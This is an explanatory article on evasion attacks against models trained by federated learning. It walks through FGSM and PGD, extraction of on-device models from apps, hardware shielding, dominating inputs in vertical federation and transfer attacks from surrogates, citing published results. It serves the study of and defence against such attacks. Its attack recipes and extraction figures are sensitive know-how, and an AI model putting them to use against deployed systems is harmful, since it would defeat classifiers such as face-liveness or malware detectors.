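# Evasion attacks on models trained by federated learning, and whether differential privacy protects against them

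## Federated learning, adversarial examples and differential privacy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, such as a phone or a hospital, trains the model on its own records and sends back an updated model instead of the records. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its name, with mobile phones in mind. Google has since used it for next-word prediction in Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that other groups have built systems that link hospitals holding medical records or banks looking for fraud.

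Like any other model, one trained by federated learning is open to evasion attacks once it is in use. In an evasion attack, someone changes an input slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Differential privacy addresses a different problem by setting a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can depend on any one person's data, and some operators of federated systems train under it. Both subjects concern how much a small change can affect a result, which has led researchers to ask whether privacy techniques also make a model harder to fool.

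### One round of training

McMahan and colleagues called their algorithm Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. It looks for the parameters θ (the numbers that define the model) with the lowest average loss over everybody's examples, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. If client k holds nₖ of the n examples and Fₖ(θ) is its average loss, the quantity to minimise is Σₖ (nₖ/n) Fₖ(θ). Nobody holds all the data, so a server coordinates the work in rounds:

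1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients.
2. It sends each of them the current global model, θₜ.
3. Each selected client splits its data into small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. It goes through its whole dataset a fixed number of times.
4. The client returns its new parameters, θₖ.
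5. The server averages what it receives, giving each client a weight proportional to its number of examples: θₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/m) θₖ, where m is the number of examples the selected clients hold between them. (The published pseudo-code writes the sum over all clients, although only the selected ones have trained.)

Averaging the parameters of neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images, making 240 updates to each network. The average of the two networks performed badly if they had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg depends on this shared start, since every selected client begins the round from θₜ. The algorithm also worked when clients' datasets differed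 in content or size, and it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method that takes a single gradient step per round.

In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) still counted FedAvg and its variants among the most popular federated learning algorithms. In the general form of these algorithms, each client sends its update, the difference θₖ − θₜ, and the server applies the combined update with its own optimiser. This form is convenient for adding privacy, as explained below.

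The loop runs in two different settings, which the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls cross-device and cross-silo. Cross-device training uses phones or other small devices. A typical application has a population of between a million and ten billion devices, selects 50 to 5,000 per round, and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Each device will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of those in a round can be expected to fail or drop out. Cross-silo training links organisations, usually between 2 and 100, which are almost always reachable and can take part in every round. Organisations may also hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a shop in one town do. FedAvg as described above assumes the more common arrangement, in which clients hold different examples described by the same features.

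In Google's newest system, phones upload encrypted training data, and secure hardware on the server runs the whole training loop, using only programs that outsiders can inspect. The phones compute no updates, so they do not need the intermediate models that FedAvg sends out. Daly and colleagues still count this as federated learning under a 2024 definition based on clients' control over their data, regardless of which machine does the computing.

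### When the attacker acts

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on a model's performance by the stage at which the attacker intervenes. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training by tampering with the data or, in federated learning, by sending the server a corrupted update. Evasion happens during deployment, when the attacker alters the input without changing the model.

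Backdoor attacks can involve both training and prediction. An attacker might add a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and label them as birds, then put the same mark on a new picture when the model is in use. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, but Avent and colleagues describe a variant in which the corrupted model classifies every green car as a bird, with or without the mark, so the attacker doesn't need to alter anything at prediction time.

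Research on the security of federated learning has concentrated on the training stage. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 papers in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*. Their summary of the malicious behaviour that security methods address lists poisoning, Byzantine attacks (clients that send arbitrary values) and Sybil attacks (one attacker posing as many clients). Abad, Picek and colleagues (2022) do include evasion in their threat model in *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning*, placing adversarial examples in the test phase, but most of what is known about evasion comes from models trained without federated learning.

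Evasion attacks predate federated learning by more than a decade. According to NIST, researchers showed in 2004 that they could get messages past linear spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found that they could use gradients to fool neural networks effectively. Real attackers often use cruder methods. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation. The methods below require a more capable attacker than the ones in that study, which is the appropriate standard for judging a defence.

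### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

Let x be an input, y its correct label and L(θ, x, y) the model's loss on it. The attacker looks for an altered input x′ that solves

maximise L(θ, x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ r.

Under the constraint, no coordinate of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, may change by more than r, the perturbation limit. Some studies limit the Euclidean length of the change instead. If the model misclassifies x′, then x′ is an adversarial example. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label minimises the loss on that label instead.

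For a neural network no formula gives the solution, so attackers approximate it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which takes a single step:

x′ = x + r · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here the attacker takes the gradient with respect to the input and holds the parameters fixed. The attacker then moves each input coordinate by the full r in the direction of the gradient's sign, which is the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues set r to 0.25 and made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of this size is visible, but people can still read the digits.

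Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the step. At each iteration the attacker computes a fresh gradient, moves by a smaller amount α, and returns to the permitted region if the step has left it:

xₛ₊₁ = Π[xₛ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₛ, y))].

The projection Π moves any coordinate that is more than r from its original value back to that limit. The attacker can start from a random point inside the region and run the procedure many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better solutions. Experiments support this conjecture but do not prove it, so an adversarial example may exist even when PGD fails to find one. A figure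 for robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack, therefore means little without the attack and the value of r.

Mądry and colleagues also defined the defender's task in the same terms, as choosing θ to minimise the expected value of the attacker's maximum. In practice, this means generating adversarial examples throughout training and teaching the model to classify them correctly, which is called adversarial training. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks reached a robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

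### A linear example

For example, suppose a classifier with two inputs has weights (2, −1) and bias −0.5. Its score is 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, and it predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. The input (1, 1) scores 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the classifier predicts the positive class.

Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate by at most r. Lowering x₁ by r reduces the score by 2r, and raising x₂ by r reduces it by another r. The score can therefore fall by at most 3r, where 3 is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker can flip the label if 3r exceeds 0.5, which means r must exceed about 0.167. With r = 0.2, the attacker submits (0.8, 1.2), which scores 1.6 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.1.

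FGSM finds this change in one step, and repeating the step gains nothing, because for a linear classifier the sign of the gradient depends only on the signs of the weights and the true label. Only one of the four ways to move both coordinates by exactly 0.2 changes the label. The other three leave the score at 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1, so random noise of the same size would usually fail to change it.

An attacker can shift a linear model's score further when the model has more inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if the model has n weights of average size m, changing each input by up to r can shift the score by r·m·n. With ten thousand inputs and weights of average size 0.1, changing each input by only 0.01 can shift the score by 10. They argued that neural networks are also vulnerable to this because designers build them to behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train.

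The calculation above is exact for linear models, and FGSM works on many networks, but neither fact shows that networks are fragile because they behave linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation directly and gives reason to doubt it. An input and its FGSM counterpart did not lie in the same linear region of the network, and the function bent more along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

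### Differential privacy in training

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a randomised procedure, in this case the procedure that turns a dataset into a trained model. Two datasets are neighbouring if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. As Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the definition, a procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets d and d′ and every set A of possible outputs,

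Pr[M(d) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ A] + δ.

With differential privacy, one person's record can multiply the probability that the trained model has any given feature by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ, which should be smaller than one divided by the number of records. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

In their work on differential privacy, Abadi and colleagues assumed that an observer trying to learn about the training data knows how the model was trained and has its parameters, partly because models stored on phones are open to hostile inspection. An evasion attacker may have the same information but wants to cause a wrong prediction.

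Their training algorithm, DP-SGD, modifies ordinary gradient descent. At each step it draws a random group of examples and computes each example's gradient separately. It then clips each gradient g to a maximum length C, replacing it by g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) is unchanged. The algorithm sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, divides by the expected group size, and takes a step in the opposite direction. Clipping limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size.

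Each training step adds to the privacy loss, so the trainer has to track the total. Abadi and colleagues devised a method that puts a tighter upper bound, ε, on this total. For 10,000 steps that each sample 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. The training run is the same in both cases, and ε is lower only because the proof is better.

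The noise multiplier σ affects the privacy guarantee, while the clipping threshold C affects how well training converges but not the guarantee, as *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) explains. This is because the algorithm adds noise in proportion to C. Two models with the same ε can therefore have been trained quite differently. Accuracy is also highly sensitive to the learning rate, the batch size and even the activation function, according to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025).

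### Protecting a whole client

Protecting single records is not enough for a keyboard, because one person may type the same private phrase many times. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage et al., 2017) therefore uses user-level DP, which keeps the same inequality but defines two datasets as neighbours if one results from adding or removing all of a single user's data. In federated learning, the protected unit is all the data of one client. This unit needs some thought when the clients are organisations, because hiding the contribution of a hospital with thousands of patients is a much stronger requirement than hiding one patient's.

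FedAvg suits this definition because it already produces one update per client. In the private version, the server selects each client independently with a fixed probability. Each selected client trains as usual and, if its whole update θₖ − θₜ is longer than a maximum length S, scales it down to S. The server averages the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise. When all clients have equal weight, the noise is proportional to S divided by the expected number of clients in the round, so it shrinks as that number grows.

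McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word model with differential privacy on data from 763,430 users. Without privacy, the model reached 17.5% accuracy after 4,120 rounds of 100 users each. The private model matched that accuracy at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹, but needed 4,980 rounds of about 5,000 users each, roughly 60 times the computation. Another setting, with more noise and fewer users per round, lowered ε to about 2.0 and accuracy to 16.3%. Privacy reduced accuracy very little here because there were so many users to average over, which would not be true of a federation of ten hospitals.

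Daly and colleagues report that Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, using a related algorithm in which the server adds the noise. At the upper end, e^ε is close to 900,000, so the formal bound alone guarantees little. Google's newer system trains models inside secure hardware, lets outside parties verify the privacy guarantee, and achieves better accuracy at smaller values of ε.

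### Two questions from 2019

Avent and colleagues covered these subjects together in their chapter on attacks and failures. They wrote that a trained model is used in largely the same way however it was trained, which suggests that federation does little to change its exposure to evasion. But FedAvg sends the model to clients during training, so a malicious client may obtain the parameters that FGSM and PGD require, and they concluded that federated learning increases the need for defences against attackers with full knowledge of the model. They also saw obstacles to adversarial training, the leading defence. It can take many passes over the data, while a phone's examples may enter training only a few times, and nobody can inspect the clients' data beforehand to choose a sensible r.

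The other question was whether privacy guarantees can serve as a defence. Avent and colleagues described differential privacy as random noise, added "at training or test time", that reduces the influence of specific data points. They discussed it at some length as protection against poisoning, where the attacker controls some of the training data and the definition applies fairly directly, but gave evasion only four sentences. The straightforward approach, they wrote, is to make the predictor itself differentially private, which randomises its predictions, while more sophisticated methods add noise and then release the most probable label. Both methods add the noise at prediction time, and they believed there was room for "further exploration in this direction". In discussing evasion, they mentioned privacy applied during training, the kind that Gboard uses, only as a possible addition to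 adversarial training, against an attacker who corrupts the model first and alters its inputs later.

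## What an attacker can know about a federated model

According to the 2019 argument, federation makes evasion easier because the server sends clients the model, and an attacker can control a client and read the model's parameters. Security researchers call this full knowledge of the model white-box access. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, while a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters. Abad and colleagues accept the argument and classify most attacks on federated learning as white-box.

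Avent and colleagues add a level of access specific to federated learning. A "stale" white-box attacker can inspect only an earlier version of the model, typically because the attacker's client took part in an intermediate round. Full white-box access can arise in cross-silo training, or in cross-device training if the attacker has many devices that the server is likely to select.

An attacker who controls one phone in a large federation is unlikely to receive a copy of the model during training. For example, if the server draws 5,000 phones per round for 1,000 rounds from a population of 100 million, any one phone has about a 5% chance of being selected, and its copy could come from any round. An attacker with 1,000 of those phones would have one selected about every 20 rounds and would usually end up with a fairly recent copy. A hospital in a federation of ten would normally see every version.

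Besides the training broadcast, an attacker can get the model from an app that makes its predictions on the phone, because the operator has to deliver the finished model to every user, including those who never helped to train it. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe this as the normal end of federated training. But a company that trains a model in its own data centre and ships it inside an app exposes it in the same way. Federation therefore adds most to the attacker's knowledge when the finished model would otherwise have stayed on a server. Google's newest system, in which phones don't need the intermediate models, removes the training broadcast, but a phone still needs a copy of the finished model to make predictions offline.

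### Clients who only read

The second step is hard to dispute for consumer apps, because anyone can install one. The attacker doesn't have to misbehave during training. Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, assume a client that follows the protocol, searches its own copy of the model for adversarial examples, and later presents them to other people's copies. Much of the work on malicious clients doesn't help against this attacker. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, point out that aggregation rules such as Krum, which screen out suspicious updates, can't detect an attacker whose updates are honest.

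### Reading a model inside an app

Li and colleagues object to the third step. Training on a phone takes place inside an app, such as Gboard, and the app's maker can encrypt or encapsulate the model. They argue that a participant would have to hack the app or intercept and decrypt its traffic to get the global model, and that either would be much harder than joining as an ordinary client.

Encapsulation did not hide the parameters of Gboard's next-word model, and Google has published the architecture. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) reports experiments on the model using parameter values extracted from the app. The paper is about privacy, and it shows that a server could reconstruct what people had typed from their updates. Google's *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) specifies a single recurrent layer of 670 units with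 word vectors of 96 dimensions. This evidence covers one model at one date, and current versions may have better protection.

Surveys of other apps suggest that Gboard was not unusual. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the device. Of these, 602, or 41%, stored their models without any encryption. Encrypted models are also at risk, because the app has to decrypt them before using them. According to the paper's abstract, the researchers could recover models from 66% of the protected apps, but the introduction reports 18 distinct models that appear in 347 apps, or 43% of the protected ones. Even with the lower figure, an outsider could obtain a model from 949 of the 1,468 apps, about 65%. The researchers deliberately used simple methods and regard their results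 as a lower bound. Many of the recovered models did jobs that people have a reason to evade, such as face recognition, checking that a face belongs to a live person, and malware detection.

These figures are several years old, and the newer evidence is mixed. *THEMIS* (2025) describes a pilot study in which an existing extraction method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models tested. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a tool that automatically extracts models from apps and could run 82.73% of them. The samples differ, so the numbers don't form a trend, but they show that encapsulation stops some attackers and that a designer shouldn't count on it. Most of the apps in these studies probably have nothing to do with federated learning, but the same difficulty arises once a federated model has to run on a stranger's phone.

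### Hiding the gradient in hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps its contents secret from the rest of the device. Avent and colleagues describe how a client could do all its training inside one. The server first checks that the expected program is running there, then sends an encrypted model that only this environment can decrypt, and the client encrypts its update before the update leaves the environment. They warn that phones might lack such hardware, or that it might have too little memory and computing power. They also consider homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers. It could hide the model during training but would require a lot of computation. For predictions made and used on the phone, the phone would also need the decryption key, which undermines the encryption.

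In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues at Google (2023) expected that this hardware might play a larger role in future features based on generative AI. Google's newest system uses it on the server, where it does not hide a model from the phone's owner.

Queyrut and colleagues designed a cheaper shield, called Pelta, specifically against evasion. They had in mind Arm's TrustZone, which in some cases offers only up to 30 MB of protected memory, while the image models they wanted to defend often exceed 500 MB. They therefore hide only the layers nearest the input. If these layers turn the input x into an intermediate result u, the chain rule gives the gradient that an attacker needs as

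∇ₓL = (∂u/∂x)ᵀ ∇ᵤL.

Pelta keeps the first factor in protected memory, along with the parameters and outputs from which an attacker could work it out. The attacker still has the second factor, which describes how u should change to raise the loss, but cannot use it to work out how to change the pixels. For a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, Pelta shields 1.34% of the model and needs about 15 MB.

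To test this, Queyrut and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that each model classified correctly, using r = 0.031. Against a shielded model, the attacker replaced the missing factor with a random operation that stretched the remaining gradient back to the size of the image. The table gives robust accuracy for three of the models under PGD and under APGD, a variant that adjusts its step size during the attack.

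| Model | PGD, no shield | PGD, shield | APGD, no shield | APGD, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-56 (convolutional) | 0.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 (convolutional) | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 57.3% |

In another test, each image went at random to either the transformer or the larger convolutional network. With both models shielded, the pair classified 98.8% of the attacked images correctly. With only the transformer shielded, the attacker focused on the convolutional network and reduced its accuracy to 0.3%, which lowered the pair's accuracy to 49.7%.

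These improvements are large, but they were measured against a weak attacker. Simply switching from PGD to APGD lowers the result for the shielded convolutional networks by 16 to 25 percentage points. Neither attack trains a substitute for the shielded layers and computes gradients through it, which is the obvious next step. Queyrut and colleagues leave this for later work, arguing that the model may become obsolete before an attacker can train the substitute. They also note that an attacker could borrow the first layers of a public model if the defender had started from one, which, as explained below, is common in phone apps. Their experiment simulated the protected memory by withholding values from the attacker. They didn't measure how protected memory affects speed, and they excluded side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces of a computation such as its timing.

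### What secrecy buys

Pelta is a deliberate form of gradient masking. It makes the gradients useless to an attacker, but the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who can run the model can find them without seeing inside it. For example, an attacker who sees only scores can recover the weights of the earlier linear classifier, whose score is 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. The input (1, 1) scores 0.5, (1.1, 1) scores 0.7, and (1, 1.1) scores 0.4. Dividing the changes from the first score by 0.1 gives the weights, 2 and −1.

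For a neural network, the same procedure estimates the gradient at one input, not the model's weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so each estimate would take 3,073 queries, although methods that try random directions can use fewer. A company that runs its model on a server can count queries and block a suspicious user. It has much less control over an app on the attacker's phone, but the app can slow the attack by showing only a label or accepting only live camera images. Avent and colleagues note that in many cases an attacker can reconstruct hidden parameters from queries alone.

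An attacker can also craft inputs against a surrogate model, which they hold in full, and hope that those inputs fool the target too. *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) found that many Android developers had fine-tuned public models, training them a little further on their own data. The researchers identified the public model closest to each app's model, crafted adversarial examples against it, and successfully attacked all ten of the apps they tried. *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) developed this into a grey-box method that builds a closer surrogate from the public model and how the developer adapted it. An attacker has the same advantage against a federation that starts from a public model. The next section examines a different surrogate, proposed by Li and colleagues, which the attacker trains on a few clients' data.

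Secrecy therefore makes an attack take more effort or work less reliably, but does not rule it out. An ordinary phone user can read less than the broadcast argument implies, but the argument's practical advice still holds. A developer should measure robust accuracy against an attacker who has the model, even if the product encapsulates it, because the encapsulation may fail after the model is in use.

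### A former client with an old copy

A hospital that leaves a federation, or a phone that takes part in a single round, may keep the model it received. Its owner then has white-box access to an outdated version of the model. Avent and colleagues name this attacker but don't measure how quickly the copy becomes less useful as training continues. The copy is in effect an unusually good surrogate for the current model, since it has the same architecture and shares part of its training history.

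FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so an old copy of the linear classifier can have quite inaccurate weights and still produce the same attack as the current model. If the old weights were (1.5, −0.2) instead of (2, −1), the attacker with r = 0.2 would still turn (1, 1) into (0.8, 1.2), which the current model misclassifies. If the second weight had been +0.2, the attacker would have lowered both inputs and submitted (0.8, 0.8), which the current model scores at 0.3 and still classifies correctly. In a neural network the signs also depend on the input, so an old copy will probably give the right sign for some pixels and the wrong sign for others.

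A copy of the model from late in training would probably work better for an attack than an early one, and retraining from a new random start would probably reduce a copy's value more than a few further rounds would. Both expectations need testing. The argument that Pelta's attacker will run out of time assumes that old copies lose their value quickly, which Queyrut and colleagues did not test. The closest evidence comes from attacks between clients whose current models differ, which a later section covers. For many phone apps, the age of a copy hardly matters, because a former participant who keeps the app also receives the latest model.

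### When one party supplies part of the input

The broadcast argument fails completely in vertical federated learning, where organisations hold different features of the same people. Each party m runs its own model fₘ on its own features xₘ and sends the output hₘ = fₘ(xₘ) to a server, which combines the outputs in a further model, f₀, to produce the prediction. No party sees f₀ or anyone else's model, so a dishonest party knows less than a phone user in the earlier cases. But every prediction needs every party's output, so the dishonest party always controls part of the input. *ADI* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) observes that in the usual, horizontal arrangement, each client has the whole model and predicts without the others.

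Pang and colleagues give the example of a financial technology company and a bank that jointly predict whether a customer deserves a high credit score. With an ordinary adversarial example, the company could alter its record of one customer and change that customer's result, but the same altered record would probably fail when combined with a different bank record. They looked for a stronger attack, which they call an adversarial dominating input: a value for the company's features that determines the prediction almost regardless of what the bank contributes. The company can also earn money from such an input, because these systems often pay the parties according to how much their data influenced each prediction.

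They proved that dominating inputs exist for two common designs, logistic regression and a neural network split between the parties. Logistic regression adds a contribution from each party and converts the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the bank's contribution always lies between −3 and 3 and the company raises its own to 8, the total lies between 5 and 11, and the probability stays above 0.993 whatever the bank's records contain.

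A contribution of 8 might stand out from the company's normal data, so Pang and colleagues also tested a bounded attack, which limits the change to each feature according to that feature's variance in ordinary data. The company can't see the bank's model, so it estimates gradients by recruiting a few accomplices, whose records reach the bank in the normal way, and observing how the joint predictions change. Twenty samples were enough on MNIST. The table shows the share of the attacker's inputs that, after a bounded change, forced the chosen label for at least 95% of the other party's test inputs. The first column gives the share that did so without any change.

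| Dataset | Unaltered inputs | Attacker has gradients from the other party's model | Attacker only observes predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 25.0% | 87.6% | 54.1% |
| Vehicle | 0.86% | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| NUS-WIDE (images and text) | 0.00% | 42.8% | 40.0% |
| MNIST (half of each image) | 0.87% | 34.5% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (half of each image) | 2.63% | 98.9% | 91.3% |

The last two columns show roughly how much it helps to hide the other party's model. Doing so helped considerably on the credit data, but elsewhere it lowered the attack's success rate by less than eight percentage points. The credit result should also be treated with caution because a quarter of the unaltered inputs already dominated, which Pang and colleagues attribute to the small dataset and to there being only two possible answers. Under a stricter test, which required the attack to control 99% of the other party's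 inputs, the success rate on MNIST fell from 33.9% to 4.85%. Still, the altered inputs were hard to spot. A classifier trained to separate them from normal ones scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, drop the accomplices and the dishonest member. Their attacker is an outsider who can alter the messages hₘ on their way to the server, but only for a limited number of clients at a time, and who knows neither the models nor the test data. The attacker has two problems to solve. One is how to alter the messages from a given set of clients. Writing η for the alteration, the attacker tries n random directions δⱼ, each scaled by a small step s, and estimates the gradient of the loss from the results:

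∇L(η) ≈ (1/(s·n)) Σⱼ δⱼ L(η + sδⱼ).

The attacker then proceeds as in PGD. The attack depends on the server answering repeated queries about the same person. Yao and colleagues assume that it does, up to a limit of Q queries, to cope with lost messages. Each estimate uses n queries, so the attacker can take at most Q/n steps, and a lower limit weakens the attack.

The attacker must also choose which clients to target, since some hold more influential features than others. There are 1,140 ways to choose three clients out of twenty. Yao and colleagues treat each combination as a slot machine whose unknown payout is the share of predictions the attacker manages to change. The attacker tries combinations in successive rounds, favours those that have changed the most predictions, and stops exploring any whose best results look worse than the current leader's average. In their experiments, this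 method found the best combination faster than the alternatives and reached the highest success rate. Authenticating the messages should stop this outside attacker, but not a dishonest member, whose altered messages would carry a valid signature.

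## Transfer attacks with a model trained on a few clients' data

Clients in a federation keep the data they trained on, so they can attack the federated model even if the federation keeps it secret. A few clients can pool their data and train a surrogate model on it. Li and colleagues consider this a more realistic threat than reading an encapsulated model. The attack works only if adversarial examples crafted against the surrogate also fool the federated model, a property called transferability.

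### Why adversarial examples transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple measure of transfer by treating the loss as linear near the input. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ the surrogate's gradient at the same point. A small change d raises the target's loss by about g·d. Suppose the limit r applies to the Euclidean length of the change. An attacker who knows the target moves a distance r along g, which raises the loss by r‖g‖. An attacker who has only the surrogate moves the same distance along ĝ, and the target's loss rises by r(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖. The second increase divided by the first is

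(ĝ·g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. At a cosine of 1 the surrogate is as useful as the target itself. At 0 the attack has no effect on the target, to first order, and below 0 it lowers the target's loss.

For example, if the target's gradient is (2, −1) and the surrogate's is (1, −1), their dot product is 3 and their lengths are √5 and √2, so their cosine is 3/√10, or about 0.95. A surrogate gradient of (1, 1) has the wrong sign in the second coordinate, and its cosine with the target's gradient is only 1/√10, or about 0.32.

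The loss rises gradually as an attacker perturbs the input, but the predicted label changes only when the score crosses the decision threshold. The earlier linear classifier, with weights (2, −1), misclassifies the input (1, 1) once an attacker lowers its score by more than 0.5. If the perturbation's Euclidean norm is limited to r = 0.3, an attacker who knows the weights can lower the score by 0.67. An attacker who uses a surrogate with weights (1, −1) can lower it by 0.64, which is still enough, but a surrogate with weights (1, 1) lowers it by only 0.21, so the attack fails.

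Most of the experiments below instead limit how much each coordinate can change, as FGSM does. The attacker then uses only the signs of ĝ, and the share of the loss increase that carries over becomes Σᵢ sign(ĝᵢ)gᵢ / Σᵢ|gᵢ|. The surrogate (1, −1) scores 1 because both its signs are right, and (1, 1) scores 1/3. The cosine therefore only roughly predicts the results of those experiments.

According to Demontis and colleagues, transfer also depends on the size of the target's input gradients and the stability of the surrogate. A target with larger input gradients is easier to attack through any surrogate, since in this approximation an attack can raise the target's loss by at most r‖g‖. If the surrogate's loss changes a lot when the attacker retrains it on a fresh sample from the same source, the attacker may find a peak in the loss that the target does not share. A surrogate trained on only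 a few clients' data is likely to have this problem.

The linear approximation becomes less reliable when an attack takes many steps. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that, in measurements on tens of pairs of models, the surrogate's and target's gradients drifted apart after the first few iterations of a repeated FGSM attack. Similar gradients at the original image therefore don't guarantee similar gradients at the final perturbed image.

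### Counting the inputs that transfer

Li and colleagues measure success by the transfer rate. This is the share of altered test inputs misclassified by the surrogate that the target also misclassifies. They count only inputs whose original versions both models classify correctly.

Suppose the surrogate correctly classifies 800 of 1,000 test images, and the attack makes it misclassify altered versions of 700 of those. The target classifies 650 of the 700 originals correctly. If it misclassifies the altered versions of 520 of these, the transfer rate is 520/650, or 80%. The rate excludes the 50 images whose originals the target already misclassified.

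The transfer rate covers only images that meet the three conditions. If the surrogate were so poor that only 100 of 1,000 images met them, an 80% transfer rate would mean that 80 of the 1,000 fooled the target. This may not matter to an attacker who can choose which inputs to submit, but a defender who wants to know how much an attack reduces accuracy also needs a figure for the whole test set.

### Pooling the data of a few clients

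Li and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training images evenly and at random among 100 clients, giving each 500 images. They trained two global models, with 10 clients per round by default: a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, and a small convolutional network common in federated learning research. They stopped training the ResNet50 when it reached 90% accuracy on unaltered images and the small network when it reached 75%. The malicious clients take part honestly until training ends. They then pool their images, train a surrogate in the ordinary centralised way, and attack it using PGD with ten steps and r = 8/255.

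The table gives transfer rates against the ResNet50. Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images, and pretraining means starting the surrogate from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks.

| Surrogate and attack | Clients whose data the attacker has | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
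| Plain surrogate, PGD | 1 | 2.49% |
| Plain surrogate, PGD | 10 | 57.69% |
| Plain surrogate, PGD | 20 | about 90% |
| Plain surrogate, PGD | 30 | 83.91% |
| Plain surrogate, PGD | 100 | 68.94% |
| Augmentation and pretraining, PGD | 1 | about 36% |
| Augmentation and pretraining, PGD | 2 | about 48% |
| Augmentation and pretraining, PGD | 7 to 10 | over 80% |
| AutoAttack | 3 | over 80% |
| AutoAttack | 10 | 85% |

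Li and colleagues give different figures for their main result in the abstract, introduction and body of their paper. According to the abstract, 3% of the clients' data is enough for a transfer rate above 80%. In the introduction, 5% of the clients give a rate of 70% with augmentation and 81% with AutoAttack, while 7% give 80% and 85%. In the body, AutoAttack exceeds 80% with three clients but reaches 85% with ten. The abstract's figure thus depends on AutoAttack, the stronger attack, and it is unclear how many clients the attacker needs to reach 85%. With PGD, the attacker needs about seven clients, plus augmentation and pretraining, to reach 80%.

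One client's 500 images are almost useless by themselves, and nearly all of the rise from about 3% to 36% comes from techniques and data that anyone can obtain. The small network was harder to attack. A surrogate trained on twenty clients' data had a transfer rate of about 50% against it, and even one trained on the full dataset reached only 56.59%.

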